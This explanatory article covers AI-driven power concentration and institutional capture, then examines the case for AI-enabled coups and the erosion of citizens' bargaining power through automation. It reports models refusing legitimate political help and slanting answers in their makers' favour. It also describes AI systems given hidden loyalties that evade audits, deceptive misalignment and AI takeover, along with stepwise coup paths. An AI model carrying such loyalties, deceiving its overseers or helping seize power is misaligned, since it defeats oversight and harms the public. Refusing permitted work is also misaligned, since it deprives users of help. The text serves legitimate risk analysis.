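# AI, the concentration of power, and the capture of institutions meant to check it

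## What power concentration and capture mean

Power concentration is the gathering of control over an economy, a state, an army or the flow of information into fewer hands. Monopolies and dictatorships are familiar forms of it. Advanced artificial intelligence makes the subject more urgent because AI systems may come to do work that rulers and companies have always needed large numbers of people to do, and because few organisations can build the best systems. Capture occurs when the powerful gain control of the regulators, courts, boards, audits and public consultations that societies set up to hold them to account, while the names and procedures stay the same. Each problem makes the other worse, because those who are rich and indispensable can capture institutions more easily, and captured institutions no longer limit further concentration.

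A small example is the AI ethics board of outside experts at Axon, the American maker of the Taser and the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a narrow pilot of a Taser mounted on a drone. Soon after the vote, and about a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon for schools and other possible sites of mass shootings. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they had joined knowing that they were "advisory only", but that Axon had now bypassed its own commitment to consult them. The members added in a later report for the Policing Project that the board had never evaluated the new use. Axon decided what to bring to its board and what to do with the board's advice. Some companies also control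 their board's funding. Meta pays for the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions, and according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, it has told members that the money may stop after 2028.

### Power and its extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Because this definition depends on outcomes rather than titles, a supplier on whom a ministry depends may have more power than the minister. Power in this sense also comes in degrees, and most concentration falls well short of what Stead and Hobbs call extreme. They keep that word for a situation with three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power; that actor or group uses it to severely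 disempower a majority of people; and the result becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Each component can come about in several ways. A developer may build up a lead in AI over years, or gain one suddenly if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Someone may also suddenly take over existing systems by hacking, by legal compulsion or by giving them a hidden loyalty. Acquisition does not require better AI, since a government can combine the AI that others also have with a security service that they lack. Disempowerment may be political, economic, military or "epistemic", meaning that the group controls what other people can know.

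Entrenchment requires removing the limits that have ended leaders' power in the past. Heads of state have needed generals and officials who could turn on them, and company chiefs have needed boards and senior executives. Citizens have been able to withhold their labour and military service. Rivals have caught up, and leaders have died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken all of these limits, including death, since values built into AI systems could outlive the people who chose them.

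*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, tells an invented story that meets all three conditions. In 2029 a company named Apex AI builds systems that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and only people with the right connections can use the most advanced tools. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict collapse, and the proposal fails. The executives never need to seize power openly, and by 2035 the two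 companies' systems filter nearly all news, briefings and advice, so hardly anyone can see what has happened.

In a different ending, another developer's model, as good as Apex's, exposes the slant in the forecasts in 2033, newspapers print the finding, and Congress dissolves the council and breaks up the merged company. A small group would still have used AI to gain power for several years, and most people would have had little say, so the first two conditions hold, but the third fails. The harm could still be grave, but it would end.

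That third condition matters most to the definition and is the hardest to check, because an order that looks permanent may simply not have fallen yet. 80,000 Hours uses an even stricter definition, under which a small number of people would have to make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government, however powerful, would be a step towards that.

### Four sources of power

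The forms of power that Stead and Hobbs list correspond closely to a scheme that the sociologist Michael Mann published in 1986. Mann pictured societies as overlapping networks of organisations and held that four kinds of network generate most power. Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, explains them as follows:

- Ideological power belongs to organisations that deal in meaning, norms and ritual. The Catholic Church is the most prominent example in history.
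- Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the things that nature provides. It gives rise to classes.
- Military power is organised physical violence, the most direct form of coercion.
- Political power is the regulation of a territory: laying down rules and settling disputes, which no other network can do for long.

Unlike most theorists, who treat armies as part of the state, Mann separated the two because the first states had little or no military capability, most states in history did not control all the armed forces on their territory, and an army that officially obeys a government can still overthrow it.

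None of the four kinds of power is the root of the others. Domhoff compares power to energy, which changes form but has no primary form. His account of medieval Europe shows how this happens. From the twelfth century, merchants were trading over longer distances and wanted protection from bandits and petty rulers, so they lent kings the money to raise larger armies. Wars in turn opened new markets to the merchants. Then, between 1302 and 1315, spearmen in close formation defeated mounted nobles in several battles. The nobles had guarded their lands with their own arms, but now they turned to the state for standing armies. Artillery that could destroy castles increased the pressure to do so. States needed large armies to survive, and could pay for them only if lords and merchants were loyal. Money had turned into military power and then into political power, though nobody had planned it.

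Apex follows a similar path. Its technical lead brings in revenue, its revenue and indispensability give it influence over the council, and the council's work gives it some control over information. A safeguard aimed at one source of power can therefore miss the danger. For example, a cap on campaign donations does nothing about a company that supplies the ministry's analysis. Domhoff holds that economic power dominates the other three in the United States, whereas Mann's scheme leaves open which source leads at a given time and place.

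### What pluralist institutions do

Pluralist institutions are arrangements that spread power among independent centres able to check one another, such as courts, legislatures, a free press, unions, rival firms and elections. Each does a different job. A newspaper can reveal an abuse but cannot punish it, while a court can punish but needs someone to bring the case and someone else to enforce the judgment. Voters can remove a government, but only at intervals and based on what they know. A single institution could in principle do all these jobs, but whoever captured it would control every check on power.

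Having many checks on power is not enough if they share a supplier. In the Apex story, the United States still has a president, a council with nine seats, news media, and citizens with AI advisers. Nearly all of them rely on systems from the same two companies, so a bias in those systems affects every check. A check is protected when the people who hold it can risk displeasing the body they are checking, because their money, legal standing and organisation come from somewhere else. This kind of check is called countervailing power.

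Power is fairly widely distributed today. 80,000 Hours notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than about a quarter of world output and that no company earns as much as 1%, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. These figures come from a world that runs on human labour and in which the main actors have broadly comparable abilities, so they are weaker evidence about how power would be distributed if one group had far better AI than the rest.

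### Capture, co-optation, lobbying and failure

A check on power can fail for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Regulatory capture occurs only when regulation serves an industry's interest at the public's expense and the industry's own actions brought that about. The Apex council is a purer case than most real ones, because the company's own systems produced the forecasts that saved its merger.

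An organisation co-opts critics or outsiders when it absorbs them into its own structure in a way that averts the threat they pose. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, convened a commission that included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. OpenAI set the commission's question, which it describes as how its philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues", and Newsday reported that the recommendations did not bind the company. The arrangement resembles co-optation, but calling it that would require evidence that it defused opposition, and Newsday thought the commission's report might equally give outsiders a standard by which to judge the company. Advisers a company picks can also still oppose it. In January 2026 a wellbeing council that OpenAI had picked unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors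 warned against erotic mode*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal.

Ordinary lobbying means trying to persuade officials who remain free to refuse. It can serve the public. Axon, for example, promoted legislation to regulate police licence-plate readers, and the members who resigned from its ethics board counted this among the good effects of their advice.

In a plain regulatory failure, rules or oversight fall short without anyone having steered them. One mild example comes from Edmonton, Canada, where police began a live trial in December 2025 of Axon body cameras that compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, the province's privacy commissioner received the required assessment on the day Axon and the police announced the trial, and the commissioner's office was still reviewing it while the cameras were already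 in use. Nothing in the report suggests that Axon had influenced the commissioner.

All four can produce a weak rule, so telling them apart takes evidence about who acted and what the officials or critics would otherwise have done. That evidence is usually scarce. A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, because the rule may be a good one.

### Formal and actual power

Economists distinguish formal (*de jure*) power, which comes from law and office, from actual (*de facto*) power, which comes from money, organisation, force or indispensability. An actor's formal and actual power often differ. Apex has only three of the nine votes, but the other six members rely on its systems for their information about the world.

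Axon's ethics board had influence even though it could not forbid anything. On its advice, Axon kept face recognition out of its products for years and withdrew a tool for collecting social-media data. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Axon halted the drone project when nine members publicly resigned. Publicity gave them a power that their vote had not, but apparently not for long, because their later report describes Axon as continuing its push.

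Meta's Oversight Board has stronger formal protection. Its money is in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, but Meta decides whether to pay more. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair Carozza announced that a further payment would secure its work through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts that payment at $13 million, though Platformer reports a significant cut in 2026, with signals of more to come. MediaPost also reports that Meta carried out about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025, which may mean that the board persuades Meta or that it has learned what Meta will accept.

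### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Experts judged severity only in fields they claimed to know, so about 80 rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

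Power centralization averaged 3.47 out of 5, ranking fourth just behind three risks at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 11% if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When the researchers asked the whole panel for its top three concerns, 23.5% chose power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

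The experts disagreed in ways the averages don't show, most of all about how likely the worst outcomes are. Saeri and colleagues found that this disagreement was larger for power centralization than for risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, because there is no historical base rate for power centralization. The panelists were also specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other people and have no proven record as forecasters.

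The 18% is the chance of a broader set of outcomes than extreme power concentration. "Catastrophic" covered a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as a global collapse of democracy, and the category included unequal benefits as well as concentrated power. The written comments were just as broad. One expert wrote about large firms squeezing AI start-ups out of the market, another about the effect of surplus wealth on house prices, and another about the gap between the global north and south. None of these is an order that nobody can reverse. The study does show that people who work on AI risk rank the broad problem near the top and expect much of it to remain despite moderate precautions. It offers little on capture, since none of the 24 risks was capture as such. The nearest, "governance failure", concerned rules that fail to keep pace with AI.

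### The positions and what divides them

Some writers worry most about an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state with far fewer human helpers than earlier coups needed. Others think automation will gradually weaken citizens' bargaining power, without any seizure, as governments stop depending on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A third group expects firms and officials that are already powerful to take over the institutions meant to check them. Critics of these views think that power will stay distributed by default, or that some concentration is worth accepting because it could reduce other dangers from AI.

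Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether control of AI is concentrated, whether a lead in AI lasts, how far democracy depends on rulers needing many people, and how much AI companies shape their own rules. People also disagree about whether outsiders who sit on boards, conduct audits or take part in consultations stay independent once a company has let them in. The hardest disagreement is about the state. People who fear a company that no one can control may want a government strong enough to inspect it and, if necessary, stop it, while those who fear a coup or a captured regulator see that same government as the thing most worth seizing and will first ask which safeguards would still hold if the wrong people ran it.

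## The case that a small group could seize a state

Every coup so far has needed soldiers to hold the buildings, officials to carry out the new orders, and workers to keep the country running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, argues that AI could replace these people, allowing a handful of plotters, or just one, to seize a state, even an established democracy. The most likely plotters, according to the report, are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI.

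The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the report appeared. They would outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and they could control robots that can do a soldier's job. Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. Its argument does not assume that a single organisation leads the field, or that engineers have learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend.

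### Why coups need people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers use the armed forces to overthrow a government suddenly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their office one by one, as happened in Venezuela, and it may be hard to say exactly when democracy ended.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a coordination game rather than a trial of strength, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to choose. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, even though choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.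 A soldier who wants only to end up on the winning side will stay loyal if he puts the coup's chances at 40% and join if he puts them at 60%, whatever he thinks of the government. The other soldiers are also guessing what he will do, so either loyalty or revolt can sustain itself once people expect it.

Plotters therefore try to make people expect the coup to succeed. They capture a radio station and make a believable announcement that the senior generals support them and the government has fallen. Then they occupy a few well-known buildings. Davidson describes another tactic in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). The plotters call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence for consent. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest this way if the rest don't know how many others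 share their view. Singh found that success correlated strongly with the ability to project control and make victory look inevitable.

The same logic protects stable democracies. American soldiers expect other soldiers to uphold the Constitution, so a general who ordered them to march on Congress would look likely to fail from the start. Even if a coup succeeds, the new rulers still have to govern. Davidson told Filan about a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. Soldiers can therefore refuse to join a coup, and the officials and workers on whom the new rulers depend can later refuse to cooperate.

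Large numbers of people are not a safeguard by themselves, though. Singh argues that soldiers who all dislike a coup may still let it succeed if each thinks the others support it. A plotter with an obedient force of machines would not need to create this belief, at least among the troops the machines had replaced.

### Three ways to do without accomplices

Forethought begins by imagining how fairly dull decisions might produce AI workforces that are loyal to one leader. An AI company builds a system to replace senior engineers. Some staff want it to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. An army that fears a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. A popular president demands that AI throughout the executive branch put presidential directives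 first, and judges under pressure let the plan proceed.

Part of the difficulty is that these leaders have real authority. Military AI has so far followed instructions, and a human operator has been responsible for keeping within the law. A machine that replaces the operator would have to judge legality itself, perhaps in a constitutional crisis in which a court and a president disagree about the law. Many people would not trust it to do so. Davidson told Filan that a robot army answering to the president alone would go against the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text rules it out.

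An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Open debate about whom AI systems should obey offers no protection against this. A legislature could write excellent rules for military AI, and the armed forces might still buy weapons that secretly obeyed a company's chief executive. One compromised system could also affect many others, since AI companies use existing systems to help build new ones. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier as AI took over AI research. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside testers almost never detected such a loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and seldom detected it when they did. Checks on training data did better.

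Finke and Casper (2026) report a milder partiality in *Corporate Loyalty*: some AI systems already play down controversies about their own makers, a kind of bias that Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules against. This bias may well be accidental, and it is far less serious than helping to overthrow a government.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. It matters even if a state never puts AI in charge of its weapons, because a few people with far better AI than everyone else could design their own weapons, hack into other people's, or out-plan their opponents. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. If such systems were common, their owners could keep one another in check. Access could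 narrow if costs rise, if governments merge the leading projects, or if one developer gets far ahead, though it is disputed whether such a lead would last. Access could also narrow within an organisation if researchers who now need the best models for their work lose their jobs to them, and if a chief executive or head of state demands unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or national security. Whoever has exclusive access would also find it easier to obtain AI systems loyal to them, openly or secretly.

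### How a head of state might do it

Davidson told Filan that openly loyal machines could be enough for a coup. In his example, tension between the United States and China is rising, and the United States is rushing to automate its armed forces. The president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics reply that such an army would let him stage a coup. People can still block the plan at this stage: legislators can refuse the money, officers can object, and companies can decline the contract. The president overcomes them through ordinary politics, helped by loyal supporters and a reputation for punishing those who resist him.

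Automation also spreads to government agencies. Civil servants can resist an order they think improper by carrying it out slowly, telling a journalist or resigning in public, but they lose that power when AI systems take over their work. The same systems let the government carry out surveillance and selective prosecution that it never had the staff to attempt.

The president now ignores the courts and the legislature. When protesters gather, he orders the machines to clear the streets. Soldiers might have refused, and Davidson points out that Donald Trump ran into friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests. The machines would not have to shoot anyone. If they sent the crowds home each time, people would soon stop doubting who was in charge. Filan suggested that a plot would need a great many loyal systems, and Davidson answered that 10% might be enough if the other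 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that tells machines to stand down when the law is unclear would therefore help the plotter, even though it sounds cautious.

The president's own allies and the wider workforce are the last to lose their vetoes. With AI able to do the work of both, the president could dismiss generals and party bosses and wait out a general strike.

None of this requires secrecy or an exceptionally intelligent AI. The best chance to prevent it comes at the start, while people are still debating what a weapons contract should say. Forethought also describes a version without military robots, in which only the head of state has access to superhuman political advice. The leader wins landslide elections, stages a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power, and uses the emergency to dissolve the legislature. That version depends much more on how far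 AI can surpass people at persuasion and strategy, which is uncertain.

### How a company leader might do it

Companies have seldom staged coups. The best-known cases are the "banana republics", where rich American firms helped to overthrow governments in poor countries. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its weapons on its own government. He said this was because the weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and because several rival firms supply the weapons. AI could remove the need for soldiers, and if one developer's systems designed most weapons, having several suppliers might no longer protect the government.

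Forethought's main path for the leader of an AI company has four steps, each of which removes somebody who could have said no:

1. The leader replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow instructions. Employees can no longer refuse the work or report it.
2. The leader gives later systems a hidden loyalty. The board and the remaining staff could stop this if they knew of it, but their veto depends on what they can find out.
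3. The armed forces inspect the company's systems and buy them. Inspectors can reject a system only if they can tell that something is wrong with it, and they may not be able to if the company's AI is far ahead of theirs.
4. The leader gives the order. The generals cannot countermand it, and machines have replaced the soldiers who might have disobeyed.

In Forethought's fictional scenario, Dr Nathan Reeves heads a centralised US government project in 2030. He starts out afraid that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, promising more rational government.

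In another of the report's scenarios, a company automates its research and then its factories, takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds a vast workforce of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny armed drones. Military inspectors and procurement offices never see the drones, and hardly any employees are left to notice them. But the scenario works only if the government lets an enormous private industrial base grow until it is too late to act.

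Davidson thinks a company's leader and a head of state would each have advantages. The company has the best AI by default, while a head of state would have to take control of it. But the company's leader must keep a secret from staff, customers and investigators, some of whom may have better tests in five years, whereas a president can do everything openly and claim a right to it. Davidson also told Filan that armed forces would probably control their weapons with hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose model. People who already worry about foreign spies would review these systems, and making every system obey one outsider might be impossible. The head of state's plan can fail at fewer points.

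### The parallel with AI takeover

Many researchers worry that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, could take power for itself. The steps would be much the same as in a coup, but the AI would serve its own goals instead of a plotter's. In both cases, AI becomes better than people at the skills that win power, institutions come to rely on it, and it then turns on those institutions with weapons it commands, hacks or builds. Filan remarked that a hidden loyalty is practically the same as deceptive misalignment, in which a system seems to share its makers' goals but has others of its own. Davidson expects hidden loyalties to become feasible first, because a plotter could put an organised research effort behind the deception, while a misaligned system would have to work it out alone.

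Some safeguards, such as thorough audits and monitoring of how companies use their computing power, would reduce the risk of both AI takeovers and human coups. Aligning AI would prevent an AI takeover but not a coup, because a system that faithfully does what one person wants is what a plotter needs. A coup could also happen if alignment failed. Forethought points out that a leader might seize power with AI that only seemed loyal, and rule until the AI seized power in turn.

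Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover. He puts them above terrorism with AI-designed germs because a great many people want more power and hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, though he says he has not studied that comparison in depth. He told Filan that extra effort to prevent coups is worth more than extra effort to prevent AI takeover, because so few people work on preventing coups.

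### Would AI obey a plotter?

AI companies train their models to refuse many harmful requests, so the models might also refuse to help a small group seize power. In March 2026, political scientist Andy Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for a routine change to a program with a plainly repressive purpose, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a commentary on a later run with 20 models, gives refusal rates from 91% for Claude Fable 5 down to zero for Llama 4 Maverick.

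*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of how 24 American and Chinese models respond to requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, in everyday life as well as politics. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of those in which the user took it from someone else. Within the second group, refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society. The models also refused AI agents more often than humans who asked for the same thing, which could hinder a plot run by AI agents. The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off. The requests also mentioned no illegal means, so a low refusal rate does not show that a model would take part in a crime.

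These results matter most for officials and campaign staff who use ordinary commercial products. Refusals do not reliably stop these users, who can try another model or divide a project into harmless-looking tasks. The results provide little evidence about the plotters in Forethought's scenarios because, as Hall acknowledges, testing the public version of a model cannot show what the leader of an AI company could do by changing it.

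Refusals can even work in a ruler's favour. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared ten models and found that those from Chinese developers were much likelier to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. They refused help with mobilising people more often than help with expressing an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. The study cannot establish whether Chinese regulation caused this. If Singh is right about coups, though, opponents of a coup most need help with organising, because they have to learn that others will resist too. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that models also refuse to help people get around rules that are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. According to a newsletter post also titled *Blind Refusal*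 (2026), a follow-up study found the same reluctance when users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios.

### Slow armies, rival systems and the danger to the plotter

A coup by military robots could happen only once the robots were in service, and armed forces are cautious buyers. Forethought replies that competition will push them to buy sooner, particularly if AI speeds up weapons research, and that a plotter would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Recent wars give this some support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists drones that track targets autonomously in Ukraine, and explains that fear of jamming pushes planners towards weapons that need no radio link. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that conflict makes decision-makers more willing to give AI risky permissions, though it also allows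 that AI could strengthen institutions. All this points to more autonomy in individual weapons, but a drone that can follow a tank is still very different from a force that can occupy a capital and police its streets.

Slow adoption would therefore block several routes. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them (a command structure that favours one person, hidden loyalties, and hacking) require the state to have already deployed autonomous forces. The fourth, secretly building up a private force, does not, and neither does an executive coup by conventional means.

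Rivals with similar systems would be a serious obstacle to the company leader. Davidson told Filan that two independent developers would provide much of the protection, because each could inspect the other's systems and one company's AI could have the power to shut down a robot controlled by the other company's AI. A head of state has less to fear from rivals. Opponents with equally good AI could get excellent advice, but they could not install their AI in the government's weapons, and it would not give them legal authority to act.

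The plotter also runs a personal risk. Filan argued that anyone who managed to give an AI a hidden loyalty should wonder whether it had another they did not know about. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, and might not accept even a 5% chance of handing the world to an AI in exchange for more power. Davidson replied that companies may release powerful models despite such doubts, and that a company's trust in its own tests might outweigh its fear of misalignment. He conceded that a plotter would want to deploy the system faster and more widely than caution allowed, so real worry about misalignment would deter some plotters, though not overconfident ones.

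In 2025 Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, a number he called "very made up". He got there by giving two doubtful steps a probability of about 40% each, or 16% for both, and then wondered whether to go higher by adding the company's path to the president's. The figure shows little more than how seriously he takes the danger.

The case depends mainly on two premises, that AI can replace soldiers and officials outright and that one person can decide whom it obeys. If either is false, the plotter still has to persuade people to cooperate. The company's path is easier to doubt than the head of state's because it also requires a large technical lead and a loyalty that nobody detects. The head of state's path depends on who can give orders to the machines and who can countermand them, which a government could settle in law before it buys the first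 robot.

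## The case that automation weakens citizens' bargaining power

Power could become concentrated even if nobody plans a coup or otherwise tries to seize it. If governments and companies no longer needed people as taxpayers, workers, customers and soldiers, ordinary decisions about hiring, budgets and equipment could leave most people with little say.

Three works from 2025 develop this idea. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho, describes a future in which the rich and powerful no longer need anyone else. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil, which gives some governments income that does not depend on their citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and the state could all drift away from human interests at once.

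### What people have to bargain with

According to Drago and Laine, large organisations have reason to care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or by revolt. Governments build schools because educated workers produce more for the state to tax. Technology companies give engineers share options and free laundry because a rival would otherwise hire them.

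Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exert deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott, from the influence they have because society cannot function without them. The second kind is easy to overlook, since no society has ever lacked it. Carvalho makes a similar point about feudal lords, who ranked far above their peasants but could not grow their own food, and so owed them protection. He imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes and employs cooks and gardeners. If it converted the factory to make robots for its own household and land, it would need fewer workers and customers, and the state would have few transactions to tax.

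Each step towards such a world could look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI make them faster. Employers stop hiring beginners and later lay off more senior staff. Carvalho notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like the median entrant in programming contests, and that its successor beat 85% of entrants. A teenager who reads about these results and the layoffs has less reason to learn to code, which makes the next generation of programmers easier to replace.

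Governments face similar incentives. Drago and Laine argue that a state that no longer taxes wages has little reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers. A country that taxes AI companies heavily to support its people may also fall behind one that does not. Companies may not need the public as customers either, because they could sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another, to governments and to the very rich.

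### Who would hold the power

Carvalho expects power to pass to a narrow economic and political elite. Drago and Laine expect it to pass to AI companies, the states that tax them, and the owners of chips, land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think even these groups could lose control. If institutions that hand decisions to AI keep outcompeting those that don't, AI systems may end up making most of the important decisions without any of them trying to take over.

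The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output and about 60% of output goes to labour, so people shape both what companies make and how they make it. Without wages, most people would lose much of that influence. In culture, ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their community. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such a belief alive. The state could come to draw its revenue from AI profits, automate its police, and pass laws too complicated for citizens to follow without an AI adviser.

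Kulveit and colleagues think damage to one system could spread to others rather than be corrected by them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it for income, and it no longer needs their taxes. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people, it gains power over what they read and hear.

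Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live well and the economy grows, but they direct a shrinking share of it. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, and people might see little warning of this in ordinary economic statistics.

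Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, whereas Drago and Laine describe theirs as what happens by default unless people act. Drago and Laine also assume that a few organisations will control AI. Carvalho worries about such concentration too, but holds that the break between elites and everyone else could happen without it, since anyone with enough capital could use cheap AI to replace workers. If he is right, breaking up the leading AI companies would not be enough to prevent it.

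### Why elites conceded the vote

Carvalho's argument draws on an economic theory of how democracy began. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why the rich men who ran nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. They answered that the alternative was revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

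An elite under threat could instead offer money and keep the vote to itself. But once the crowds go home and the danger has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this in advance. Giving the poor the vote is a more believable promise because it lets them set taxes in years without unrest too.

For example, in an invented country of 100 people, ten are rich and earn 110 a year each, and ninety are poor and earn 10 each, for a total of 2,000. A successful revolt would permanently destroy half of the economy, but the ninety would share the rest and get about 11.1 each, more than they earn now. In the simplest version of the model, the poor gain from a revolt whenever the rich's share of income (here 55%) is larger than the share of output the revolt would destroy (50%).

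Suppose the highest workable tax is 20% and the government divides the proceeds equally among all 100 people. A poor person then has 12 a year. But if the poor can organise a revolt in only two years out of five, and the rich pay the tax only in those years, a poor person averages 10.8 a year, and revolt is still the better choice. With the vote, each poor person has 12 every year and no reason to revolt.

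If citizens could threaten revolt in four years out of five, temporary payments would average 11.6, which would be enough to prevent one. A frequent threat can make citizens less likely to get the vote, because it makes the promise of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got full democracy.

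Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper. The current version of the model, in Acemoglu's (2026) lecture slides for *14.773 Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, includes a middle range of cases in which the elite may or may not extend the vote and a revolution can still break out.

### The same bargain after automation

The slides also allow the elite to use force. When temporary payments would not prevent a revolt, the elite has to choose between conceding the vote and holding out. Leaving aside the lower value that people put on future income, it concedes if

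*C* < *p* × *H*

where *C* is the share of its income that it would lose each year under democracy, *p* is the share of years in which serious unrest threatens, and *H* is the share of its income that holding out would cost in such a year, through repression and lost production.

In the invented country, a rich person would pay 22 in tax and get 4 back, a net loss of 18 from an income of 110, or about 16%. If holding out costs the elite half its income in a year of unrest, and unrest threatens in two years out of five, the expected cost is 20% of income. That is more than the tax would take, so the elite concedes.

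Now suppose that automation doubles total output to 4,000 but cuts the earnings of the poor to 2 each, so that the rich earn 382 each. The same 20% tax would cost the rich about 18% of their income. But machines would do most of the work and the policing, so a year of unrest would cost the rich only 5%.

| Share of the elite's income | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of conceding the vote | 16% | 18% |
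| Cost of holding out in a year of unrest | 50% | 5% |
| Expected yearly cost, with unrest in two years out of five | 20% | 2% |
| Cheaper choice | Concede | Hold out |

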